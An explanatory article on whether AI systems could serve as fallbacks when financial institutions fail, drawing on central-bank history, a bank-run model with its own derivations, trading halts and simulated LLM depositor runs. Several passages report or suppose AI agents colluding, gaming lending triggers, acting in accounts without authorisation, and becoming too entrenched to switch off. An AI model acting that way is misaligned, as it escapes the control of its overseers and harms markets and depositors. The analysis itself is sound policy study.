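# AI as a fallback when human institutions fail in a crisis, and the risks of relying on it

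## What would it mean for an AI system to be a fallback?

A fallback takes over a function when the person or system normally responsible cannot perform it. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts, data centres keep standby servers, and central banks lend to commercial banks when other lenders stop. AI systems can now do much of the work of analysts, engineers and officials, so people could in principle use them to keep payments moving or a public service running in a crisis until the humans in charge recover. Very few AI systems have yet done this in a real crisis. Most of the evidence comes from history, simpler automation, models and experiments, and findings from one of these sources may not hold for another.

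### The lender of last resort

A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but invests most of their money in assets it cannot sell quickly without a loss. This works as long as only a few depositors want cash on the same day. In a run, people rush to withdraw because they expect others to do so, and even a sound bank can run out of cash. The fallback in a run is a lender of last resort, usually the central bank.

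The United States needed a fallback in March 2023. On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and was looking for new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March, and the run spread to two other banks. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025), written by Federal Reserve staff, describes how the central bank had the new Bank Term Funding Program ready by Monday morning. The program lent to banks for up to a year and accepted their government securities as collateral at face value, even though rising interest rates had pushed the market price lower. Banks could therefore raise cash without selling at a loss.

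A fallback's trigger is the condition or decision that activates it. Here the trigger was a decision made on Sunday 12 March, when the Federal Reserve's board formally found that "unusual and exigent circumstances" existed, as the law requires, and the Treasury Secretary gave approval. Other triggers, such as a share index falling by a set percentage, need no judgement on the day.

Handback is the return of control from the fallback to the people or institution normally responsible. The program stopped making new loans on 11 March 2024, and the Federal Reserve (2024) pointed banks back to the discount window, its permanent lending facility. A year later, the Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) to Congress showed that banks had repaid everything, with no losses.

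The handback was about as complete as one could ask for, but it did not go smoothly. New lending peaked in January 2024, ten months after the panic, at $78 billion in a single week. By then the program's interest rate had fallen below the rate banks could earn on deposits at the central bank, and Arseneau and colleagues think some banks were borrowing for profit. The board changed the terms that month. It is also hard to say how much of the calm the program produced, because the government had guaranteed every deposit at two of the failed banks on the same Sunday, and the economists do not try to separate the two effects.

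A fallback can calm a crisis partly because people expect it to step in. Overend Gurney, the largest dealer in short-term commercial debt in London, collapsed on 10 May 1866 after the Bank of England judged it insolvent and refused to rescue it. When the panic reached sound firms, the Bank lent to them on a scale it had never attempted. It used up 85% of its cash reserves in three days, according to *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016). An 1844 law tied the quantity of banknotes to the Bank's gold, so the government suspended the law to let it print more. The Bank never had to print the extra notes, and Lewis (2016), in *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, concludes that the expectation that the Bank would step in was enough to stop the panic.

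Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, turned the episode into rules that central bankers still cite. They should lend freely, against good security, at a high rate of interest, and make clear in advance that they will lend. The other rules may not be enough without the last one, because depositors who doubt the lender keep withdrawing their money, and the lender then needs far more money than if they had believed it.

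### Three ways an institution fails

Institutions can fail because they cannot act, because they cannot agree, or because people no longer believe them. A fallback that helps with one of these failures may be useless for another.

Incapacity is the simplest kind of failure. On 21 November 1985, a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to pass on securities it was handling for other institutions. A human institution stood in for the broken computer when the New York branch of the Federal Reserve lent the bank $22.6 billion, a record at the time (Ennis and Price 2015, *Discount Window Lending*). Paul Volcker, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, attributed the failure to "something in the nature of a glitch" (Los Angeles Times, *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*). It was clear what the bank ought to do, but for a day it was unable to do it.

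In a deadlock, the institution works but the people who must decide cannot agree. The Bank of England came close in 1858, when its directors split over whether to restrict lending to brokers like Overend Gurney. Some worried that easy access to the Bank had led brokers to keep too little cash of their own. The Governor, Sheffield Neave, broke the tie with a casting vote. The deadlock ended immediately because the Bank already had a fallback: a tie triggers the casting vote, which produces a decision, and the directors vote as usual at the next meeting.

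Lost trust is harder to repair from outside. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with a history of failures in risk management and compliance, came under pressure in the same weeks as the American banks. It announced that it would draw on emergency support from the Swiss central bank, but this did not keep it independent, and its rival UBS soon agreed to a merger. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had also tried to reassure depositors with their announcement of 8 March, but it frightened them.

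Political scientists classify state failure in a similar way. Ziaja, Grävingholt and Kreibaum (2019) look for weakness in a state's control of violence, its capacity to provide basic services, and its legitimacy (the population's consent to the state's claim to rule). In data on 171 countries, they found six typical combinations of these weaknesses. Their scheme has no separate category for deadlock, and banks have no equivalent of control of violence. But it does distinguish capacity from legitimacy, which matters a good deal for machines because working software would have solved the Bank of New York's problem, while it is much less clear what software could have done for Credit Suisse.

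### Three roles for a machine

A machine can advise the people in charge, carry out a rule that people fixed in advance, or decide for itself what to do.

AI systems already commonly give advice in crises. The University of Birmingham's *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty* describes machine-learning systems that forecast floods, model the spread of disease and map migration for governments and aid organisations. It also warns that when software sorts events and sets thresholds, it affects what people treat as a crisis before anyone has made a decision, and that real-time forecasts make deliberation look like delay.

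A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount, and an automatic liquidity facility would lend once stated conditions were met. In both cases, a machine carries out a rule that people decided on beforehand.

A machine that decides for itself has a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides this freedom into five levels according to what the user still does: operate the system, collaborate with it, act as its consultant, approve its actions, or only observe. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable system ask before every step, or let a limited one run unattended if its task is narrow enough.

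One fallback can also combine the roles, because somebody or something has to activate it, run the function and decide when to hand it back. Computer engineers distinguish failover, in which a standby server takes over automatically, from switchover, in which a person makes the change. People activated the 2023 lending program, and its terms were fixed in advance. An AI system might run payments during an outage while people decided when to start and stop it. That is a far more modest proposal than a system that also judges for itself whether the emergency is over.

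### Rules, trained models and agents

The technology a fallback uses matters as much as its role. Anyone can read a fixed rule and work out beforehand what it will do, but the rule can fail in situations its writers did not foresee.

A trained model's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from written rules, so people find out what it does mainly by testing it, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, makes a similar distinction. It excludes systems that only execute rules written by people and treats the capability to infer as the mark of AI. It adds that some AI systems keep changing while in use.

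An AI agent is an AI system that carries out sequences of actions with little human involvement. It usually consists of one or more trained models plus software that lets them act, for example by sending a payment or changing a setting. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so a small early mistake can grow. The good record of a circuit breaker is therefore little evidence of how well a trained model would work, and a model that gives sound advice in a test may do worse as an agent, where its later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones.

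### The case for an AI fallback

The best argument for an AI fallback is speed. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in a day, and officials put together their response over a weekend, while banks were closed. They would not have two days to respond to a run that peaked on a Tuesday morning. An automated system could also monitor several markets at once, at all hours.

AI may also make speed more necessary. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model to study what happens as financial firms adopt AI. They find that crises become faster and more severe because AI processes information better, acts sooner and draws on common data. If they are right, human authorities will react too slowly to keep up. But the same qualities that would let AI step in quickly also speed up the crisis in their model.

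Another argument is that AI can handle complexity. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems (2025)*, a Bank of Canada paper, tested whether ChatGPT's reasoning model could manage a bank's cash during the day in a simulated payment system. The model had to keep a reserve and delay payments as little as possible, despite sudden shortages and competing payments. Without specialist training, it closely matched what prudent cash managers do. This is encouraging, though the shocks were simulated and the model only recommended actions.

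Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, support the claim that a machine does not panic. They reran a laboratory experiment, first done with 32 financial professionals, using four language models from 2025 or earlier. Each trader in the experiment receives a private clue about an asset's value and can also see how others have traded. The models based their decisions on their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders set aside their own information and act on what others have done, accounted for at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

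However, when Hansen and Lee used red to signal good news and green to signal bad, the models made very few rational decisions, presumably because they had learned people's usual associations with those colours from the training data.

A different experiment points the other way. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put AI agents in the place of depositors. In each episode, fifteen agents running on the same model decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. Across seven leading models, the bank failed in 77% of episodes, and with four of the models it failed every time. When the agents could form coalitions whose members bound themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

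These results are compatible. Traders in the first experiment are often right to ignore the crowd, but a depositor who does so in the second may lose everything. Withdrawing is therefore reasonable for each depositor, even though the bank fails when fifteen agents do it. Whether an AI system panics seems to depend at least as much on the situation as on the model. Neither experiment tested an AI system as the lender of last resort, which is the role a fallback would have.

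A better model does not necessarily make a safer system. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems (2026)* found that the mistakes of AI trading agents become more alike as the models improve, and that agents relying on the same misleading information can make a market less stable than traders acting at random would. *Machine Spirits (2026)* found large differences between models in simulated asset markets, so a result for one model may not hold for another. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance (2026)* points out that nobody has yet established which behaviour would dominate in live markets.

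### Four tests

Speed and calm are reasons to consider an AI fallback. Whether to rely on one depends on whether it is available when called, competent in an unfamiliar situation, accepted by the people it affects, and reversible.

*The AI Resilience Gap (2026)*, which is about people as the backup for AI, argues that a fallback that is documented but not resourced is no control at all. It needs staff who keep up their skills and practice regularly. An AI system should likewise count as available only once someone has connected it, paid for it and tried it out. The Federal Reserve could open the 2023 program within a day because it built the program on the machinery of its existing discount window.

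*The Law of Stop (2026)* proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to sustain a defined minimum when an AI system goes down, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. An AI fallback could reasonably be judged competent by the same standard, rather than by whether it maintains normal service. But it would have to meet that standard in conditions that few people have seen before. In 2023 a permanent lending facility already existed, on terms fixed in advance, but officials still thought they needed a new one designed around the particular losses that were frightening depositors. A trained model might have made that change where a fixed rule could not, but its designers would have had few past crises to test it on.

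Accepting a fallback can mean believing that it will work or accepting that it has the right to make decisions. A bank panic tends to obscure this difference, because depositors in 1866 only had to believe that the Bank of England would lend. People who live under a government's decisions can believe that a system works and still deny that it has any right to rule them. Legitimacy is the acceptance of that right by the people affected, and an AI system will need more of it the further it moves from lending cash towards exercising authority.

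Reversibility requires more than a legal right to switch the system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* asks whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", since an organisation can keep full authority over a system but have no workable way to do without it. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, contrasts AI with circuit breakers: an exchange can suspend trading, but shutting down an AI system that other systems depend on might cause more disruption than leaving it running. Such dependence can lead to lock-in, a situation that is very hard to change. The 2023 lending program avoided lock-in with loans that fell due within a year, a published closing date, and a discount window that stayed open throughout.

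## Can automated support stop a financial run?

In March 2023 the Federal Reserve had a weekend to design its lending program. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that a central bank would have that long in a run led by AI systems. They want central banks to set the terms of emergency lending in advance and let it start automatically. Their argument relies on the model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe. The model's mathematics also helps show which part of a run an automatic lender could stop.

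### Who runs and who stays

Danielsson and Uthemann start with many investors who have money in the financial system, for example as deposits. After a shock, each investor must either run, by withdrawing or selling, or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run, *a*, is at least as large as the system's resilience, θ (theta). A system with a resilience of 0.4 survives if 39% of investors run and fails if 40% do.

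An investor who runs gets 0 whether or not there is a crisis. Staying costs *c*, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold a position, and earns *b* if there is no crisis, where *b* is greater than *c*. An investor who stays therefore gains *b* − *c* if the system survives and loses *c* if it fails. Each investor wants to do whatever the others will do.

If all investors knew θ exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, the model could not predict the outcome. Staying would make sense if everyone expected the others to stay, and running would make sense if everyone expected a run. Danielsson and Uthemann get around this with a method from the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which each investor has a private estimate of θ that is slightly wrong. Investors run if their own estimate falls below a cut-off. An investor whose estimate sits exactly on the cut-off cannot tell whether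 the others are more worried or less, so every value of *a* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. At the critical level of resilience, θ*, this investor puts the chance of survival at θ*, and staying earns *b*θ* − *c* on average. The investor is indifferent when that equals 0, which gives

θ* = *c*/*b*

The system fails whenever its resilience is below the threshold θ*, so a higher threshold means more crises. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, every system with a resilience below 0.5 fails.

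AI may read financial data better than people do, which would make the private estimates more precise. In the model this does not change the threshold, because *c*/*b* does not include the size of the errors, but it does change how many investors run when resilience is close to the threshold. In an example made up for this reference, the threshold is 0.5 and the errors are spread evenly over a range of 0.1 in either direction. At a resilience of 0.52, 40% of investors run needlessly and the system survives. At 0.48, 60% run and it fails. If the errors shrink to a tenth of that size, nobody runs at 0.52 and everybody runs at 0.48. Better information therefore prevents some needless withdrawals, but it also means that more investors run at the same time when the system does fail.

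In the policy brief *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. Central banks might then see calm markets and wrongly conclude that AI had made the system safer.

Shared information causes a different problem. If investors also see a public signal, such as a market price or a news report, and it is precise enough compared with their private estimates, the model again has more than one possible outcome. The same system may survive or fail depending on what investors expect of each other. AI systems make this more likely because they tend to learn from the same data and share similar designs. Almost anything they can all see might then set off a run, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could be enough.

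### What speed adds

Some people who try to run do not get out in time. The model gives human investors a probability *p* of succeeding, while AI investors always succeed. Anyone who fails to get out receives the same payoff as someone who stayed. If μ (mu) is the share of investors that are AI systems, the threshold becomes

θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

The bracket is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried to run at once. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and human attempts succeed 60% of the time, so *p* is 0.6. The threshold is then 0.30 with no AI investors, 0.40 when half the investors are AI systems, and 0.50 when all of them are. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 were equally likely, crises would occur in 30% of cases with no AI investors and in 50% with only AI investors.

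The formula does not depend on investors being intelligent. Humans who could always withdraw instantly would produce the same threshold of 0.50. AI's effect therefore depends on how slow people are now, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate *p*. If it is already 0.9, a complete switch to AI raises the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50. The depositors who ran on Silicon Valley Bank used ordinary online banking, which suggests that *p* can be quite high for some people. A small number of large depositors drove run-like outflows at 22 banks in March 2023, according to research on payments data cited in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026).

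Most households, by contrast, never try to run. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that depositor inertia and technical hurdles make it unlikely that an AI agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. This inertia is missing from the model, where all investors pay attention and make a choice. An agent that checked interest rates every night for a customer who never did would therefore add to the danger in a way the formula doesn't capture. The 0.30 and 0.50 are best read as showing the direction of the effect.

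### Lending that starts by itself

A standing facility is a central bank's offer to lend or buy on terms fixed in advance. One example is the Federal Reserve's discount window, where a bank must ask for a loan. Under the "triggered facilities" in Danielsson and Uthemann's policy brief, banks would automatically gain access to cash and securities from the central bank when chosen market indicators reached preset levels. Other firms might also qualify if they play a large part in an important market.

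Taking people out of the decision makes support faster, and it could also prevent some runs if nobody doubts that the support will come. A private AI system deciding whether to run will take into account how it expects the central bank to respond. If the central bank seems unprepared, the system may run when it would otherwise have stayed. But a strategy that pays off only when prices fall by 20% is pointless if the central bank will certainly step in once they have fallen by 10%.

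Danielsson and Uthemann make this argument in words. The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Keep the payoffs as they were, but suppose that investors who stay receive an amount *g* in a crisis, where *g* is less than *c*. They now end up with *g* − *c* instead of −*c*. Suppose also that everyone who runs gets out. The investor on the cut-off still puts the chance of survival at θ*, and is indifferent when

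θ*(*b* − *c*) + (1 − θ*)(*g* − *c*) = 0

Solving for θ* gives

θ* = (*c* − *g*)/(*b* − *g*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, a promise of 0.25 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33. Systems with a resilience between those two values would fail without the promise but survive with it. The central bank pays only when resilience is below 0.33, because otherwise the run never starts.

When some of the investors are slower humans, the bracket from the earlier formula multiplies this result. The table keeps *p* at 0.6.

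| Share of AI investors (μ) | Threshold without a promise | Threshold with *g* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With the central bank's promise to pay, an all-AI market is nearly as safe as an all-human market without it. But this depends on investors believing the promise. If they think there is a 50% chance that the central bank will pay, the promise is worth 0.125 to them, and the threshold in the all-AI market is 0.43 instead of 0.33. Halving the promise's credibility therefore removes more than half of its benefit. Bagehot's advice to make the commitment clear in advance also holds in this model.

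In the original paper, Danielsson and Uthemann write that automatic facilities "raise the cut-off" and so discourage everyone from leaving. But by their own definition, a higher threshold means more crises, so a facility that works should lower it. They may have had a different cut-off in mind, such as how bad the news has to be before investors run. The sentence also refers to the case with precise public signals, where the formula no longer gives a single threshold. The argument still holds despite these problems with the wording.

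It is harder to say what would give *g* a real value. If a bank is sound and only short of cash, a loan helps the depositors who stay, but if its debts exceed its assets, the loan mostly helps those who leave first. An automatic facility would have to distinguish these cases within minutes, using information that officials struggle to assemble in days. It could also encourage moral hazard (taking less care because someone else will bear the loss), which would reduce the resilience that is held fixed in the model.

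As a safeguard, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest collateral requirements and haircuts agreed in advance. A haircut means lending less than the collateral is worth, which protects the central bank if the price falls. But in 2023 the Federal Reserve calmed depositors by accepting bonds at face value when their market price was lower. A facility with ordinary haircuts would have lent less against the same bonds. Its designers would have to decide years ahead how generous to be, without knowing what would cause the crisis.

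The policy brief also describes a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's own AI system monitors for emerging weaknesses. In a crisis, it would query private firms' AI systems on how they would respond to various interventions, then carry out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision. This might work better in a crisis that no fixed rule anticipated. But investors could not count on a rescue whose terms the system had yet to work out, so this version would lose some of the deterrent effect. Private firms would also have a reason to make their systems give answers that led to a more generous rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn of wrong-way risk, the risk that a system is least reliable when the most depends on it.

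In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives a further reason to prefer fixed rules. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. This puts central banks at a disadvantage when they deal with markets. He recommends simpler and more robust rules, less vagueness about what the central bank will do, and separate markets in which humans remain available as the fallback. Central banks have often kept their intentions vague so that investors would not take a rescue for granted, but his argument implies that vagueness does more harm when the other side is better at guessing.

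### What trading halts have shown

Circuit breakers have a track record in crises, although the traders in those crises were people and fairly simple algorithms. A trading halt prevents investors from leaving, rather than making it more attractive to stay as emergency lending does. In the model, a halt reduces the share of investors who can get out, which should lower the threshold and prevent some crises.

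The best example of a trading halt that worked comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The two federal regulators of American markets reconstructed that afternoon in a joint report. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading but ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

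The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after it ended, and a few traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The stock market had a separate circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. A five-second halt was enough where a machine had been selling faster than the available buyers could absorb, but each halt protected only its own market. American regulators later lowered the first trigger for the whole stock market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

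China's experience was much worse. From 1 January 2016, a rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell through both limits. On 7 January it did so again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The index rose by about 2% the next day.

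Traders who see a halt coming have a reason to sell before it arrives, which pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's rule made it stronger by putting the limits so close together. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a further 2% fall would trap them until the next day. Investors were also frightened that week because China had let its currency weaken and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the breaker caused. But prices fell quickly from the first limit to the second on both days, which fits the magnet effect well. The model cannot show this effect because its investors choose only once and no halt is approaching while they decide.

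As the pandemic spread in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted American stock trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. The next limit, at 13%, was far enough away that traders did not have to rush to sell before trading stopped again, and the index never reached it. But the halts did not end the crisis, since investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less than before.

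Share prices reached their lowest point on 23 March 2020. That day the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy as many government bonds as markets needed and would support corporate bonds for the first time. Congress was also about to agree on a large spending package, so the Fed's announcement was not the only reason for the recovery. Still, borrowing became easier for companies well before the Fed's corporate bond programs made their first purchases in May. Those programs could have grown to $750 billion but bought only about $14 billion in all. An automatic facility is supposed to have the same effect, but in this case officials could design the promise after they had seen the crisis.

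Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, but they think AI systems may learn to anticipate halts and get around them. Chinese investors have already anticipated halts without AI. Traders could game a known trigger for emergency lending in a different way, because they want to avoid a halt but may want a rescue to begin. A group of AI systems could profit by pushing prices down to the level at which the central bank starts to buy. Danielsson and Uthemann give an example of a strategy that the promise of support makes unprofitable, but it covers only price falls beyond the trigger. Until prices reach the trigger, investors can still gain by selling before everyone else.

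### AI agents in simulated runs

There is little direct evidence of how AI agents would behave in a crisis. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that firms did not yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to simulations.

The most significant official effort is Project Logos, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents built on language models manage portfolios under the same controlled conditions as managers that follow simple written rules. The researchers will watch how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints, and will look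 for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to a project poster, they also plan to study stress and test ways of influencing the agents. The project was still under way in June 2026, with a proof-of-concept report planned but no findings yet. Because its agents are portfolio managers, the results should be more relevant to a rush to sell assets than to a run on deposits.

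The simulated bank run experiment by Fu and colleagues offers some evidence on what stops a run. Its three remedies all let depositors commit to keeping their money in the bank for a while. The bank could pay them to commit or ask them to sign an unpaid agreement, or depositors could form a coalition. Banks survived in 8 of 35 episodes with no remedy, 19 with paid commitments, 25 with the unpaid agreement and 26 with coalitions.

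Payment did worse than a free agreement partly because the bank had to fund it. Each promised bonus counted as a debt, which pushed a weak bank closer to failure, so banks made few offers. A central bank's promise would avoid this problem because it comes from outside the troubled bank. However, the experiment did not include a lender of last resort, so it does not show how the agents would have responded to one.

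Timing seems to matter more than money. Across the simulations, episodes in which participants had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. In a related simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, 26 of the 29 failures came before the company's first investments had paid out. Some of this pattern may reflect differences between the models, since a model that tends to commit early may also tend to stay. But the pattern fits the case for having support in place before a run begins.

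Commitments from some depositors also made the others less likely to withdraw, which is the effect a central bank's promise is meant to have. With no remedy, the uncommitted depositors' average probability of withdrawing rose towards 53%, while under coalitions it stayed near 20%. One agent explained that it was likely to stay because it could see how much others had committed and that nobody had withdrawn.

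Results differed widely between models. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived all five episodes without any remedy, while with one of OpenAI's models it failed in all five, even when the agents could form a coalition. The experiment ran only five episodes for each combination of model and remedy, and all the depositors in an episode used the same model, unlike the customers of a real bank.

The way the agents made decisions may also have made the banks more fragile. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the decision at random. An agent that reports 5% in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, but a person who was 95% sure of staying would probably just stay. The 77% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often real banks would fail. The comparison between remedies is more useful because the agents decided this way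 in every version of the experiment.

Rajan and Ruaño instead used a language model to stand in for human depositors. Their simulated banks pay withdrawals from cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of requests per round. Depositors differ in how much risk they accept and how far they trust what others say. They can also post messages on a network modeled on Twitter activity in March 2023. The simulation covered 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points. Runs were more likely and faster when depositors had more connections to each other, even when the bank's finances were the same. When bad news could spread between banks, the risk of failure stayed low until the spillover setting reached about 0.10, then jumped.

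An automatic trigger may react too late to a sudden jump like this, because the indicators it monitors may look normal until the run is well under way. The simulation also gives modest support to promises made in advance. In a scenario based on the 2023 crisis, uninsured depositors were substantially more likely to withdraw than insured ones. Deposit insurance resembles the promise *g* in the derivation above, since it guarantees a payment to people who stay.

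However, real depositors may not behave like a language model. Rajan and Ruaño found that their model reproduced the main patterns seen in laboratory experiments on bank runs, but they present the simulation as a proof of concept, not a forecast. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in simulated asset markets kept prices close to the assets' real value and produced few bubbles, unlike people in the same kind of experiment. It concludes that researchers should not use such models to imitate human traders. Language models may imitate people better in some situations than in others, but Rajan and Ruaño's percentages need more support than a single laboratory comparison.

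The kind of AI matters too. *Ex machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and Leonello, compares two kinds of artificial investor in a game about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors, which learn by trial and error, coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default. Investors built on language models understood the structure of the game but differed in their beliefs about what would happen, which made their behaviour harder to predict.

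Danielsson and Uthemann's theoretical model treats AI as a rational decision-maker that takes into account the central bank's promise of automatic lending, but some systems may not do so. A language model could at least read the announcement. A system that learns only from past rewards would presumably not respond to a facility that had never been used in its training, however firmly the central bank had committed to it. Central banks might have to publish simulations of their facilities for firms to train their systems on, or get the facilities into the training data some other way.

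### Stopping the agents without stopping payments

If support fails to persuade AI agents to stay, the authorities could try to stop them by force. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June, Sarah Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for research, along with the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. At the time, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Her colleague Jonathan Hall has since warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents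 could amplify market stress*.

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, whatever the cause, while a kill switch turns off a particular system, so somebody must first work out which one is at fault. That is difficult when many agents respond to each other and each is doing what its owner asked. In the bank run simulations, no agent was faulty and none had been instructed to cause a collapse, so there was no malfunctioning model to turn off. Stopping all AI trading would avoid the need to find the system at fault, but it would also remove the agents that were buying.

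The Bank of England's AI Consortium is a group of experts from finance, technology and universities. In February 2026, some members asked whether a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions, for example by blocking payments across the financial system when it shuts off a system (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also suggested that AI agents may act too quickly for people to decide in time whether to use the switch. Some members questioned whether AI creates new risks in markets compared with older algorithmic trading. These are the members' own views and do not commit the Bank.

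The concern about payments is especially serious in a bank run, because a withdrawal is a payment. Shops and employers can carry on when an exchange halts share trading for 15 minutes, but a bank that blocks outgoing transfers to stop a run also blocks wages, rent and payments to suppliers. Banks have suspended withdrawals in past panics, and in the standard theory of bank runs, suspension can prevent a panic, as can full deposit insurance. But customers who fear a suspension have the same reason to get out early as Chinese investors had in January 2016. A switch that automatically blocked transfers after a certain outflow could cause the run it was meant to stop, particularly if AI agents were monitoring the outflow.

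Slowing agents down may be more practical than shutting them off. In the same speech in November 2026, Barr warned that agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) reported in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告* (2026) that Barr wanted banks to verify a customer's explicit consent to specific actions and put technical limits on what agents can do. Barr offered these measures mainly as conditions for adopting the technology successfully, but they would also affect the speed term in Danielsson and Uthemann's formula. If a consent check made AI agents no more likely than people to get out in time, the threshold in the earlier example would return from 0.50 to 0.30, and ordinary payments could continue.

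Such a check adds little delay if customers give their agents permission in advance, and many will want to, since an agent that has to wake its owner for approval is less useful. The check also works only on agents that a bank can recognise. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

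## Will the fallback work in the crisis it is kept for?

Automatic lending by central banks is still a proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real run. But aircraft and power grids have used automated protection for decades, and some of it has had to act in real emergencies. Most of it follows fixed rules and is far simpler than a trained model, but its record helps show what makes a fallback reliable and how one can fail after years of good service.

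### Taking over from a pilot

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted or have passed out from the force of a tight turn. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When a collision is close, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the jet is on a safe path.

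In May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet dived towards the ground with its afterburner on. The instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) pulled the F-16 out of the dive, and the trainee woke up in time to take over. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving about a dozen F-16 pilots. This is the manufacturer's own count, but these cases are easier to judge than most because flight data show where the jet was heading before the system acted.

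Avoiding the ground is a good task for a machine. Everyone agrees on the goal, and the system can measure nearly everything it needs. The terrain does not react to what the system does, and physics does not change in an emergency. Engineers could test the system by repeatedly flying at mountains with a test pilot on board. A takeover lasts only seconds, and the pilot is still in the seat when it ends.

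The designers also ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, so the system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Acting earlier might save a few more jets, but pilots would soon switch off a system that kept taking control during low flights.

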